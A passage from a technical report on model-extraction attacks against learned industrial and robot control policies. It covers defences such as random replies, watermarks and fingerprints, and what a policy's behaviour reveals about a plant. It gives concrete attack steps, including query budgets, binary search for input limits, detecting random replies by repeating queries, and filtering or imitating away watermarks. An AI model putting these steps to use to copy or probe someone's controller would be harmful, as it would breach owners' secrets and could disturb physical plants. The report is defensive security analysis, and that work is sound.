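Sensor readings have no common scale. One input might be a water temperature near 45, the next a pressure near 200,000 and the next a valve opening between 0 and 1. An attacker who guesses too narrow a range never sees how the policy behaves in most of its working conditions. Guessing too wide a range wastes queries, and the waste multiplies with each input. If a policy has 11 inputs, the attacker's range for each is ten times too wide and the queries are spread evenly, only one query in 100 billion has all 11 values in the right range.

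For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues adapted data-free model extraction, an image method that trains a generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits the search. Without a fixed range, an almost endless number of odd inputs cause disagreement, and the generator keeps producing them near its starting point instead of moving to where the plant operates. The team tried scaling the generator's output by 1, 10 and 100 and changing its final layer, but every version produced poor copies.

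### Using difficulty as a guide

The new attack rests on the hypothesis that a trained policy is harder to copy in realistic states than in unrealistic ones. Training shapes the policy in detail for the states it meets, where similar readings may need quite different actions. In other states, training has had little influence and the policy's behaviour tends to be simpler. If the hypothesis holds, an attacker can search for the plant's operating conditions by looking for states where a copy imitates the policy poorly.

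The attacker describes the state distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input, treating the inputs as independent and normally distributed. The first guess is μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw states from the current guess, send them to the original and record its actions. A round uses 100,000 queries, or 100,000 times the average σ if that is larger.
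2. Train the copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning. The error measure is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few wild replies don't dominate.
3. Train a discriminator, R̂, to tell the original's pairs of states and actions from the copy's. It learns to output values near 1 for the copy and near 0 for the original.
4. Give each state a weight and use the weighted states to calculate a new mean and standard deviation.

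The weight is w = −ln R̂(s, a\*), where a\* is the original's action in state s. When the copy imitates badly, the discriminator recognises the original's action easily, R̂ is close to 0 and the weight is large. The new values for each input are

μ′ = Σ w·s / Σ w  and  σ′² = Σ w·(s − μ′)² / Σ w

In an example with a single input and a starting guess of 0, the samples might be −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. A weight of 0.1 means the discriminator gave the original's action a score of 0.90, wrongly classifying it as the copy's, while a weight of 1.0 means a score of 0.37. The weights add up to 2.5 and the weighted samples add up to −0.1 + 0 + 0.4 + 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.9, so the new mean is 4.9/2.5 = 1.96. The same weights give a new standard deviation of 1.11. The next round therefore draws mostly values between −0.3 and 4.2, compared with between −2 and 2 in the first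 round.

Some of that movement comes from the lopsided sample, whose unweighted average is already 1. With 100,000 samples, the unweighted average would be almost exactly 0, so only the weights could move the mean.

The attacker also needs to know which round produced the best guess, but cannot compare the guesses with the real plant. So in every round the attacker trains a fresh network on the same number of queries and measures its error on pairs held back from training. The attacker then picks the round with the *largest* error, on the hypothesis that its states were the most realistic, and trains the final copy from scratch on the replies to one million queries from that distribution. Reserving these queries from a total of five million leaves enough for at most 40 rounds of searching.

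### Testing the hypothesis

Zhuang and colleagues measure the gap between the real state distribution S and the guess Ŝ by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(S‖Ŝ) = average over real states s of [ln S(s) − ln Ŝ(s)]

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the guess gives less probability to states that really occur. For one normally distributed input it works out as

½ · [σ²/σ̂² + (μ − μ̂)²/σ̂² − 1 + ln(σ̂²/σ²)]

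where μ and σ are the true values and μ̂ and σ̂ the guessed ones. If the spread is right and the mean is off by d standard deviations, this is simply d²/2. A divergence of 0.5 is then an error of one standard deviation, and 4.5 is an error of three. Only the researchers can calculate this figure, because it requires the true distribution, which they estimated from a million states of the original running its task.

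To test whether more realistic guesses make copying harder, the team built 600 artificial guesses for each of three tasks. Each guess had the correct spread, but its means were off by random amounts of up to four standard deviations. They trained a copy on 100,000 queries from each guess and compared the copy's error with the guess's divergence from the truth. As predicted, copies did worse when the guess was closer to the truth, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.84, 0.78 and 0.81 for the three tasks.

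That is good support for the hypothesis near the true distribution. It doesn't show that the same relation holds far from it, or when the spread is also wrong, and an attacker who knows nothing about the sensors could easily start with such a guess. The attack's results on HalfCheetah, the task with the worst starting guess, give some reason for doubt, because the average divergence rose from 19.6 to 21.4 over the first two million queries before it began to fall.

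### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used three standard locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged figure, Walker2D has two legs, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. The inputs are mostly positions and velocities of body parts. A second set used a simulated Franka Emika Panda robot arm, which had to reach a point, pick up and place an object, or slide an object to a target. The table gives averages over five runs of the attack.

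| Task | Inputs | Commands | Return ratio, 10 million queries | Return ratio, 50 million queries | Divergence, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 96% | 97% | 2.7 → 0.5 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 | 97% | 97% | 3.9 → 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 40% | 64% | 19.6 → 4.7 |
| Panda, reach | 12 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 4.5 → 2.2 |
| Panda, pick and place | 25 | 4 | 70% | 41% | 4.5 → 2.5 |
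| Panda, slide | 24 | 3 | 3% | 21% | 4.5 → 1.1 |

On Hopper, the copy earned 97% of the original's return after five million queries. The best competing method, random states with a standard deviation of 10, reached 70% and then dropped below 25% as the query budget grew. The attack is unreliable with far fewer queries. At two million, the average copy earned 55% of the original's return, with a spread of 34 percentage points between runs. The Walker2D copy needed ten million queries to get from 36% to 97%.

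For HalfCheetah, Zhuang and colleagues report 47% after 50 million queries in the comparison that tests their defence, but an average of 64%, with a spread of 12 points, over five runs with the same number of queries. By either figure, the copy is much worse than the original, even after ten times as many queries as Hopper needed. The final divergence of 4.7 is equivalent to a mean three standard deviations from the original's.

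Copying a controller this way takes little computing. The attack on the locomotion tasks finished within two hours on one gaming graphics card, whereas training the original controllers took 12 hours to two days. Nearly all of the attacker's difficulty is in getting the controller's replies to queries.

The copy had nearly the same network layout as the original, which the attacker isn't supposed to know, so the attack was a little easier than the stated assumptions allow. The team also tried copies with 4, 6 or 10 layers, or with half as many neurons per layer. The estimates of the state distribution stayed fairly accurate, but the copies' returns varied more because small errors in the actions accumulate over a run. The tests measure the copies' return, not their fidelity to the original.

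### What the Panda tests add

The Panda experiments used a simulated arm, although the paper presents them as real-world policy stealing. The source of the policies was realistic, however. Independent contributors had trained them with a different algorithm and posted them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so the attack had to work on networks that its designers had not built.

The starting guess was much less realistic. The usual guess, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, happened to be so close to the true values that it left little to improve. The team therefore started from the true mean of each input plus three true standard deviations, and kept the true spread. An attacker who could do that would already know the scale of every sensor. The tests show that the attack can correct a shift in the means when the scales are right, which is much easier than finding both.

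The divergences in the table must be averages per input. A shift of three standard deviations gives a divergence of 4.5 for one input, and all three tasks start at 4.5 even though they have 12, 25 and 24 inputs. The total divergence across a large state is therefore many times greater than the published figure.

Because Panda rewards are negative, the team also adjusted the return ratio, measuring both policies' returns from −50, the worst possible value. The original sliding policy averaged −12, so a ratio of 21% means that its copy averaged about −42.

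The sliding task had the best estimate of the state distribution but the worst copy. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this is because the robot acts mainly at the start, when it pushes the object, and then waits for it to arrive. Most of the training data therefore shows the arm doing nothing important. In a cooling plant, a copy could likewise fail to learn the few decisions to start or stop a chiller because most of the data would show routine ones.

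More queries didn't reliably help either. The pick-and-place copies got worse when the number of queries rose from 10 million to 50 million, even though the estimated distribution was no different. Setting aside three million queries for the final training, instead of one million, raised the result at 50 million from 41% to 80%. An attacker without a simulator couldn't measure any of these returns, so they couldn't tell a good copy from a bad one before using it.

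### Forty-seven years or fourteen hours

BCOOLER and the hotel valve policy make one decision every five minutes, and at that pace five million queries would take 47.5 years. At 100 queries a second, they would take 13.9 hours, and the 50 million used on HalfCheetah would take just under six days. The attack is therefore useless against the live control loop of a slow plant but quite practical against a separate interface that answers as fast as it can.

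Besides speed, an attacker needs a separate interface because each reply in the live loop is also a command. Someone who fed random states into a chiller controller's sensor link would send the plant erratic setpoints, and staff would notice long before the copy was accurate. The attack also needs each reply to depend only on the state just sent, which isn't the case if the service remembers earlier readings or limits each command according to the last one.

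Zhuang and colleagues consider two situations. In one, an attacker can reach someone else's networked policy but doesn't know what it controls. In the other, the attacker could interact with the plant but finds it too slow, costly or dangerous, or fears detection. They argue that the spread of connected devices makes both situations common, but they name no industrial controller that outsiders can query. Of the systems described earlier, the hotel design comes closest to this because its policy runs as a web service.

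Even there, 100 queries a second would be 30,000 times the normal load. BCOOLER would have particular trouble keeping up, because searching through candidate actions at that rate could require 100 million network predictions a second. One million queries at 100 a second take less than three hours. An attacker could query more slowly, but BCOOLER's daily retraining would then change the policy during the attack. Retraining would affect the estimated state distribution less than the copy. If the owner retrains the policy on similar conditions, the attacker can reuse the old estimate and needs queries only for a new copy.

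An engine control unit on a test bench is a more promising target, as it was for the attacks that rely on observation. The buyer could feed artificial signals into its sensor inputs. At 750 engine cycles a minute and one reply per cycle, five million queries take between four and five days. But the attack assumes control over the complete state, and a buyer could not set the eight values that the hydrogen-diesel policy receives from the engine model.

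An attacker with unlimited queries would also usually have some idea of the input ranges. Someone inside a building's network who can query the policy can often read the sensors too, and a customer of a cloud control service sends it readings from their own plant. Such people would have little use for the search. Zhuang and colleagues found that queries drawn using only the true mean and standard deviation of each input were enough to copy the locomotion policies by ordinary supervised learning. Their full attack is mainly useful as a warning that keeping the ranges secret may not prevent copying. It also gives the attacker an estimate of those ranges, which is itself a leak (see *What a policy reveals about sensors and plant*).

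### When the first guess is far out

A starting guess of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 suits simulated robots, whose joint positions and speeds are mostly small numbers, but plant sensors report in engineering units. If a chilled-water reading averages 45°F with a standard deviation of 2°F, the formula above gives a starting divergence of about 1,013 for that input. That is about 50 times the average for HalfCheetah, the attack's weakest result in the locomotion tests.

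The search could in principle move that far. A weighted average lies within the range of the samples, and 100,000 normal draws seldom go beyond four and a half standard deviations, so the mean would need at least ten rounds to get from 0 to 45 if the spread stayed at 1, which is a practical number. Finding the right direction is harder. If the policy behaves simply everywhere near the starting guess, the copy imitates it equally well everywhere there, so the weights are nearly equal and the mean barely moves.

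The attack's pruning step could make this worse. Before the discriminator is trained, it discards every pair in which any command is exactly −1 or 1, because the networks in these tests tend to output these values when their inputs are far from normal. Someone who queries a chiller policy with water at 0°F might get only extreme commands and have to discard every pair. Pruning also assumes that a healthy controller rarely uses its limits. That is reasonable for a robot's joints, but in a building a fully closed valve is an ordinary command, and an on/off command encoded as −1 and 1 is always at a limit.

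A wider starting spread increases the number of queries per round, which grows with the average σ. For example, suppose 49 of a policy's 50 inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the last, a pressure in pascals, has a standard deviation of 5,000. The average is about 101, so each round would use about ten million queries. A competent attacker would rescale the pressure input, but would first have to work out which input it was.

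How much of this applies depends on where the software rescales sensor readings, which owners may never have considered a security matter. Engineers usually rescale readings to a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 before passing them to a network. If the program that calls the policy does the rescaling, the query interface accepts numbers that already match the attacker's first guess, and random queries with ordinary cloning may be enough. If the rescaling happens behind the interface, the attacker has to work in raw units. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how bad the first guess can be before the attack fails. In a related test, they trained copies on deliberately wrong distributions and found that errors in the spread did less harm than errors in the mean.

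Treating the inputs as independent worked in the locomotion tasks, even though the real states were strongly correlated and far from normally distributed. Including correlations gave lower and less consistent returns because there was more to estimate. For 50 inputs, the simple version has 100 numbers to estimate and the full version has 1,325. But many queries would describe physically impossible plant states, such as an on/off pump with a value of 0.4 or water that leaves a running chiller warmer than it entered. An owner who checked whether incoming states were physically possible could easily spot these queries.

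### Answering bad queries at random

Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence based on input limits that the owner knows and the attacker doesn't. The owner records the minimum and maximum of every input during training. When a query falls outside those limits, the policy returns an action drawn at random from the full range of commands. Otherwise, it answers normally. The team thinks refusing out-of-range queries would be a mistake because each refusal would show the attacker where the limits are.

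No network can learn to predict random replies, so unrealistic states become at least as hard to imitate as realistic ones, and the attacker can no longer use difficulty to find realistic plant states. The defence also catches most early queries, because a single out-of-range value triggers it. If each of 17 inputs has a 90% chance of being within its limits, only 17% of queries get a true answer. With 50 inputs, as at one of BCOOLER's sites, the share is about 0.5%.

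In the three locomotion tasks, with 50 million queries each, the undefended attack reduced the divergence by 83% on Hopper, 83% on Walker2D and 75% on HalfCheetah, and the copies' return ratios were 98%, 101% and 47%. With the defence, the divergence ended within 9% of its starting value in every task, and no copy's return ratio exceeded 7%. These effects are large, but the attacker didn't know about the defence and didn't try to get round it.

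An attacker may be able to get round this defence without much difficulty. The original policies in these tests always gave the same answer to the same state, so an attacker could send each query twice and discard any state that drew two different replies. The remaining states would make up the valid region, which the owner wanted to hide. Zhuang and colleagues foresee that an attacker might analyse the variance of the replies. They suggest that the policy could instead answer a query outside the limits as if it were a fixed or random point within them.

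Using a single fixed point seems a poor choice, because every bad query would then get the same answer. A copy would learn that answer immediately, and the contrast between easy and hard regions would return. If the owner used a new random point each time, an attacker could detect the substitution by sending the same query twice. The owner could avoid both problems by calculating the substitute point from the query with a secret key, so that repeated queries get the same point but neighbouring ones do not. That variant would need testing, and none of the three options helps against an attacker who has found the sensor ranges in a manual.

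### Why random replies don't belong in the live loop

Zhuang and colleagues say that the defence doesn't reduce the policy's usefulness, because valid queries still get correct answers. That holds in a simulator, where every sensor works and conditions resemble those in training. In a plant, however, a broken wire, a failed sensor or record heat can produce readings outside the training range. The policy would then issue random commands when correct control matters most.

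For BCOOLER, a random action could select any permitted water setpoint and any permitted number of pumps and cooling towers, then select again five minutes later. The building management system's checks and the limit on switching chillers would contain some of the damage. The hotel's rate limit would slow the valve's random movements but not stop them. In the hydrogen-diesel engine, random values could reach the cylinder on the next cycle unless an interlock stopped them.

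Such readings could cause trouble even if they were rare. With 50 inputs, any one of them can take a state outside its recorded limits. If that happened in 1% of decisions, a controller that acts every five minutes would issue about three random commands a day. The defence would also let anyone who can alter a sensor signal replace the policy's commands with random ones by pushing one reading slightly past its limit, without having to copy the policy first.

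A controller that receives an implausible reading should hand control to fixed rules, as BCOOLER's fallback did. An owner who wants to use random replies should therefore confine them to an interface that cannot move any equipment, and give the live control loop its own authenticated connection to the policy. The owner can then also limit queries on the outside interface (see *What an operator should assess before deployment*) without delaying commands to the plant.

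## Unauthorised use of a copied controller

Unauthorised use means running a policy, or an imitation of it, on a plant or for a purpose that the policy's owner has not permitted. It can happen in four different ways.

A competitor may sell a product that contains a copy of the controller. The owner can buy that product and test it, but has to show that its policy was derived from the original and not developed independently. A customer may exceed the licence, for example by installing a chiller controller at a second site or running it after the contract ends. The customer already has a working file, so they don't need the copying methods described above.

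An intruder may operate the original controller, either by breaking in and switching it on or by sending it readings from another plant and using its outputs. No copy exists, so the evidence will be login records and network logs. Finally, someone may lawfully buy a product such as an engine control unit, study it on a test bench and train an imitation. This may be legal, although the controller's owner will object.

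### Reverse engineering and trade secrets

A trained policy can qualify as a trade secret under EU Directive 2016/943 and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which define the term similarly. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Both laws allow some reverse engineering. Under Article 3 of the directive, a person may lawfully acquire a trade secret by "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a legally valid duty to limit such acquisition, which a contract can create. The US act prohibits acquiring secrets by "improper means", which include theft, bribery and electronic espionage but expressly exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. The buyer with the test bench therefore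 probably breaks neither law unless a contract forbids reverse engineering, although a patent or copyright claim might still succeed.

The other cases are easier for the owner. Article 4 of the directive covers unauthorised copying of electronic files and use in breach of a contract. It also covers selling goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or should have known about the theft. But a competitor who trained a similar policy independently has done nothing wrong, so any technical test of ownership must not identify that policy as a copy.

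### What a copy is worth at another plant

A controller built for one site may be nearly useless at another, because its network takes a fixed list of inputs in a fixed order. DeepThermal's policies had different numbers of inputs and commands at different power stations, so a policy copied from one station might not even run on another's readings.

A copied controller that accepts another plant's readings can still choose the wrong setpoint. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint suited a chiller whose sensor read high. At a plant with an accurate sensor, the same setpoint would make the water two degrees too warm.

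A copied controller is usually most useful in the plant it came from, so the most plausible offender is a customer who exceeds a licence. If a campus spends $1 million a year on electricity for cooling and the controller saves 9% of that, the controller is worth at most about $90,000 a year to it. An unlicensed copy would not receive the original's daily retraining, so it would probably save less as machines wore out and were replaced.

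Controllers for mass-produced parts are much more attractive to a competitor. A policy for a throttle valve should suit every valve of the same design, apart from differences caused by manufacturing tolerances and wear, so a thief could copy it once and sell it many times. Copying the hydrogen-diesel engine's controller would mostly save engineering work. Sharma's team would have needed less than two hours to record its training data at 1,500 revolutions a minute, but it first had to convert the engine, build the test rig and design the reward. Robots fall in between, since two factories may own identical arms but use them for different jobs.

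Running a copy is also a safety risk, because much of what protects a plant is outside the network. BCOOLER's network files don't include its rules or its automatic return to the old controller, and an imitation that has learned to reproduce the rules' effects has nothing to enforce them. The hotel valve's rate limit is also separate software. If the new plant lacks interlocks too, a bad command can reach the machinery (see *When a wrong command causes physical damage*).

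A copied controller receives no updates. If the owner of the original discovers that the policy behaves badly in freezing weather and corrects it, only paying customers get the correction. The copy's user cannot easily ask the owner for help, and staff at the plant may not know that their controller is unsupported.

### Secret answers to unusual states

Most methods of proving ownership use a *watermark*, a behaviour the owner adds to a policy to recognise copies. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained a CartPole policy to take secret actions in states that never occur in the normal task. They chose four states with the cart 5 units from the centre and the pole at 25 degrees, just beyond the task's stated ranges of 4.8 units and 24 degrees.

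The correct answers alternate between right and left. Each correct answer earns a point and leads to the next state, and the fourth leads back to the first state. A wrong answer ends the run. During training, one episode of this loop followed every ten episodes of the normal task.

To check a suspect policy, the owner runs it in the loop and observes its actions. The marked policy scored the maximum of 500 in both CartPole and the loop. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 in CartPole, but averaged only 1.4 to 2.8 in the loop. The watermark therefore did not reduce performance in CartPole, although training took longer.

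A score of 500 is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because the loop has only four states and a deterministic policy needs only four correct actions. If an unrelated policy's action in each of these unusual states were effectively a coin flip, one in 16 such policies would pass. Commands with many possible values would make a coincidence much less likely. A longer loop would too, but it would require more training.

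A thief can also hide the watermark by screening the inputs, because the secret states lie outside the normal range. Any controller that switches to fixed rules when a reading is implausible would hide it too, even if its user didn't intend this. The random-reply defence that Zhuang's team proposed against query attacks would also hide the watermark in the owner's own policy.

### Unusual answers to ordinary states

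*Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) puts the watermark in states that occur in normal operation. The method searches for *damage-free* states, where the policy is not much more likely to choose one action than another and can still finish the task with a good score whichever action it takes. In a cooling plant, the choice between two identical chillers on a mild day might qualify. An extra reward then trains the policy to favour an unusual action in a sequence of these states.

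The owner checks a suspect controller by running it through the same sequence of states and collecting 10,000 actions at each state to estimate the probability of each action. The owner then adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences between these probabilities and the marked policy's along the sequence. An average total of 0.5 or less counts as a match.

| | Cart-Pole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
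| Marked policies recognised | 96.7% | 100% |
| Unmarked policies wrongly accused | 4.2% of 120 | 1.6% of 80 |
| Average score of marked policies | 197.6 | 201.6 |
| Score that counts as solving the task | 195 | 200 |

These figures are for policies that learned the watermark during their original training. An owner who tested 100 independently developed controllers at the Cart-Pole error rate would wrongly accuse about four of their makers, so a match would justify further investigation but probably not a lawsuit. The marked policies solved both tasks, but the watermark's exact effect on performance is unclear without the unmarked policies' average scores.

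Chen and colleagues also modified the marked policies as a thief might, by training them a little more or storing their weights at half the precision. The test still recognised between 91.5% and 98.3% of them. The rate was lower, between 83% and 95.8%, when the owner had added the watermark to a finished policy.

The test would be impossible on a live chiller plant. At one decision every five minutes, collecting 10,000 actions would take 35 days, and the plant would have to stay in the same state throughout. The owner would need to run the suspect product on a test bench or query it through an interface. If the suspect policy were deterministic, one action per state would be enough.

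### Shared mistakes as fingerprints

*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) identifies a policy by weaknesses it already has, without changing its training. The *fingerprint* is a set of masks, each a small, fixed change that can be added to almost any state to make the original policy choose a wrong action, but that has little effect on independently trained policies. A copied file should make the same mistakes as the original.

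During a test, the verifier adds a mask to the suspect controller's inputs for 40 steps and compares its actions with the original's in the same altered states. If the actions agree at least half the time, that mask counts as a vote for theft. The verdict is the majority vote across ten masks.

Tekgul and Asokan tested this method on the Atari games Pong and MsPacman, with six original policies and thirty independent ones. Exact copies agreed with the originals almost all the time, and the vote identified no independent policy as a copy. The method worked only with a fixed set of actions, although they suggest that a verifier could measure how far a continuous command, such as a valve position, moves from its original value.

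A fingerprint doesn't reduce performance in normal operation, but testing for it disturbs the controller. In Pong, the test lowered the score by an average of 22% of the gap between the normal score and the worst possible one, compared with 2% in MsPacman. On a plant with a five-minute cycle, one mask would mislead the controller for three hours and twenty minutes, which is a good reason to test a purchased copy in a laboratory. The owner also needs independently trained policies for comparison, which are expensive to produce for a real plant. This study used five for each original.

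A thief can also remove the fingerprint. After extra training to resist small input changes, one stolen Pong policy agreed with the original only 4% of the time under the masks but still played as well as before. An owner can prepare for this by giving the policy the same training before taking the fingerprints. Agreement in Pong then stayed between 84% and 89% when the thief repeated the training. In MsPacman, the preparation worked for one version of the stolen policy but not for another, which had lost more than half of its performance.

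### Watermarks in a robot's movements

All these tests require access to the suspect's inputs, which an owner who sees a rival's robot across a factory floor doesn't have. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, designed a watermark called CoNoCo that a camera can detect. It uses the random variation that many learned controllers add to their commands:

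command = μ + Σ·W

Here μ is the policy's preferred command, Σ sets the amount of variation and W is random noise. CoNoCo replaces the ordinary noise with noise generated from a secret number and concentrated in a secret band of frequencies. The probability of each command at any single moment stays the same, and only the pattern over time changes.

The verifier films the robot, estimates its speed and regenerates the secret noise. They then calculate the *coherency* of the two signals, a measure of how closely they are related at each frequency, from 0 to 1. Inertia and other steady, linear effects alter the size and timing of a movement but leave coherency unchanged, so a watermark in the motor torques can still show up in the speed of a limb. In the idealised case,

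coherency² = R / (R + 1)

where R is the watermark's power divided by the power of everything else in the signal, including the robot's normal movement. If the two are equally strong, coherency is 0.71. If the watermark has a tenth of the power, coherency is 0.30.

Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on a real RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot, using motion-capture cameras. In 40 repetitions of 50 seconds each, or about 1,000 decisions, CoNoCo's detection was among the best of the four methods compared, and the robot performed as well as without the watermark. Detection from ordinary video was nearly perfect in simulated tasks. The watermark interfered with one simulated pendulum until the team moved the watermark to lower frequencies.

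This could be useful after an accident, when a robot's own records may be damaged or altered. The method suits robots much better than process plants. It needs a policy that still acts somewhat randomly after training, and owners of expensive machinery may prefer to switch the randomness off. A slow plant would also need days to make as many decisions as the robot made in 50 seconds. The hotel's fixed rule against valve movements below 2% would probably erase a faint watermark before it reached the valve.

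A thief who finds the secret band could also filter it out. Amir and colleagues argue that this would damage the controller, but their demonstration used an artificial signal with 60% of its content inside the band. In *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related watermark made of sine waves. Filtering reduced detection from 82% to 17% on one robot policy and from 95% to 18% on another, and changed the commands only modestly. Sine waves are easier to find than CoNoCo's noise, so this result suggests a weakness in CoNoCo but does not prove it.

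### A watermark in the random seed

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They learn largely from recorded demonstrations, whereas the controllers above learn by trial and error. Many of them start from a set of random numbers, the *seed*, and turn it into a short sequence of motor commands. Liu and colleagues hide their watermark there:

new seed = √(1 − β²) · ordinary seed + β · keyed numbers

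The keyed numbers come from a secret key and have the same normal distribution as the ordinary seed, so the new seed looks just as random. The tests set the strength β to its maximum of 1, so the key determined the whole seed, but in at most five command sequences per run.

The verifier records the commands that reach the motors, which were 7 to 16 of the model's 30 or 32 outputs. They then use the owner's model, along with the images and instruction from the run, to search for a seed that would have produced those commands. Finally, they compare that seed with the numbers from the owner's key and from 32 wrong keys.

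Liu and colleagues tested two models on two sets of simulated robot tasks. Combining the evidence from 16 runs, they detected the watermark every time in all four combinations of model and task set. The detection threshold was meant to allow 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 2.4% in one combination. The robots' success rates changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points, with no consistent loss. Sixteen runs were also always enough to identify the right key among 33, so an owner who gave each customer a different key could find out whose copy had leaked.

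Someone reselling the model as a sealed service can still alter its commands before they reach the robot. In the most vulnerable combination, strongly smoothing them or adding jitter reduced detection to below 20%, even with 64 runs, while the robot still did its tasks well.

### Policies that need a key to work

An owner can also try to prevent unauthorised use by training a policy to perform well only when its input includes a secret key. A stolen copy would control the plant badly without the key, so the owner would not have to examine suspect products. The idea comes from a patent application, which can describe an invention that has not been tested.

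If a policy issues bad commands without its key, a thief who does not know about the key might install the file and run a plant on those commands. A legitimate plant that lost its key through a software fault would get bad commands too. Encrypting the file would be safer, since a controller that cannot load its policy issues no commands and the old rules can take over. Neither approach stops a customer with the key from exceeding the licence. Someone who records the plant's readings and the working policy's commands can also train a copy that does not need the key.

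### What imitation removes

Imitation can also remove watermarks. In their 2020 study of extraction, Chen and colleagues put Behzadan and Hsu's watermark into Cart-Pole policies trained with three algorithms and then copied the policies by imitation. The copies earned the same reward as the originals in the normal task, but they behaved quite differently in the loop of secret states, so the watermark was gone. The attacker didn't need to know about the watermark. Imitation uses states from normal operation, which never include the secret ones, so the copy can't learn how the original responds to them.

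| Method | What the verifier must observe | Test against imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret states (Behzadan and Hsu) | Replies to out-of-range states | Watermark lost |
| Ordinary states (Chen and colleagues, 2021) | Repeated replies in chosen states | None |
| FLARE (Tekgul and Asokan) | Replies to altered inputs, from suspect and original | None completed |
| CoNoCo (Amir and colleagues) | The robot's movement | None |
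| Keyed seed (Liu and colleagues) | Motor commands, images and instructions | Watermark lost |

In their 2021 paper, Chen's team dismissed a similar kind of copying because it needs a lot of data and computing. That is hard to reconcile with their own 2020 results, in which imitation took about as much effort as training a new policy. A faithful imitation might well inherit this watermark, because the watermark lies in ordinary states, but the attacker's recordings would have to include those states. Tekgul and Asokan tried the 2020 imitation attack on their game policies but could not produce good copies, possibly because the original experiments used simpler tasks.

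Liu and colleagues trained new models on the outputs of their watermarked ones. They measured detection as the chance that a watermarked run scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection on the copies was 0.504 and 0.508. The watermark is hidden so well in the random seed that the commands contain no regular pattern for a copy to learn.

A less hidden version did better, with detection after imitation between 0.74 and 0.87. It used the robot's current state to choose from a small table of fixed biases, which gave the commands a repeatable pattern. But a thief can notice a repeatable pattern more easily, and the small table allows far fewer distinct keys.

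Plant owners may already have something similar without adding a watermark. BCOOLER's tendency to request 47°F appeared in its ordinary commands, so an imitator would probably copy it. If a competitor's controller made the same two-degree correction at a plant with accurate sensors, the correction would have no engineering purpose, and the owner would have good grounds to ask where the controller came from.

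## What a policy reveals about sensors and plant

Someone who taps the sensor link reads the plant's measurements directly. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that an attacker who intercepts a policy's states, and optionally its actions and rewards, can mount powerful attacks without knowing its weights or training a copy in the owner's environment. Tapping the link is an ordinary data breach that could happen just as easily with a rule-based controller.

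An attacker can also infer facts about the plant from how the policy behaves, though in much less detail than from intercepted sensor readings. An eavesdropper on the hotel's sensor link could learn that one room was warm at three in the afternoon, while someone who queried the valve policy would learn at most what temperatures it usually receives. Encrypting the link stops the eavesdropper but does not protect the policy's replies to queries.

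| Fact about the plant or policy | Behaviour that could disclose it |
|---|---|
| Input ranges | Replies become simple, random or absent outside them |
| Sensor types | An input's average and spread match a familiar quantity |
| Preprocessing | Every input has an average of 0 and a spread of 1 |
| Plant dynamics | The commands suit one version of the plant better than others |
| Reward | The policy consistently gives up one benefit for another |
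| Training settings | Policies trained in different ways respond differently to unusual states |

### Recognising a sensor by its numbers

Zhuang and colleagues claim that an attacker can estimate the state distribution by searching for states where the policy is hard to imitate, and can use that estimate to learn sensor types and preprocessing methods. They add that this could help the attacker develop their own control system.

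Suppose the search finds an input with a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 1. Air pressure at sea level averages about 101 kilopascals and varies by about 1 kilopascal with the weather, so a pressure sensor is a good guess. But the input could also be the temperature of warm water in degrees Fahrenheit. At a site 1,600 metres above sea level, the same sensor would average about 83.5, which is much harder to recognise.

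Suppose the owner's software subtracts the mean from each reading and divides by the standard deviation before the reading reaches the query interface. Every input, including pressure, then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker learns that the owner standardises the readings, but nothing about what any sensor measures.

Zhuang and colleagues measured how close the estimated distribution came to the true one and how well the copy performed, but they did not test their claim by trying to identify any sensor from the estimate. Their search would also start far from the true distribution in the pressure example. With the usual starting guess of 0, the divergence for that input would be about 5,100, roughly five times the figure for a chilled-water reading of 45°F.

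If the search succeeded, it would reveal a sensor's type more readily than how heavily the plant runs. The final divergence for Hopper equalled an error of one standard deviation in the mean. In the example, that would put the estimate at 100 or 102, either of which still looks like air pressure. For a pump that is on 70% of the time, with on recorded as 1 and off as 0, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The same relative error would put the estimate anywhere between 0.24 and 1.16, making it almost useless for judging how much the pump runs.

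*Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models* (2023) comes closer to a direct test. Its attack uses trajectories, the records of a policy's runs, to infer which variables the policy observed and their values. The abstract reports a high success rate for both. This supports the idea that a policy's behaviour can disclose what it observes, but an attacker with records of real runs has a large advantage over one who can only send the policy invented states.

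### Finding the limits from refusals

An attacker can find a policy's input ranges much faster if the interface refuses invalid states, a design Zhuang and colleagues advise against. Starting from one accepted state, the attacker can raise a single input until the interface refuses it, then repeatedly try the midpoint between the highest accepted value and the lowest refused one. Twenty halvings narrow the gap by a factor of about a million. A policy with 50 inputs has 100 limits, two per input, so finding them all takes about 2,000 queries, or 20 seconds at 100 queries a second.

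Random replies slow this search only slightly, because an attacker can usually detect them by sending each query twice. An error message such as "supply temperature out of range" is worse, because it also names the sensor.

### Rescaling hides the sensors but helps a thief
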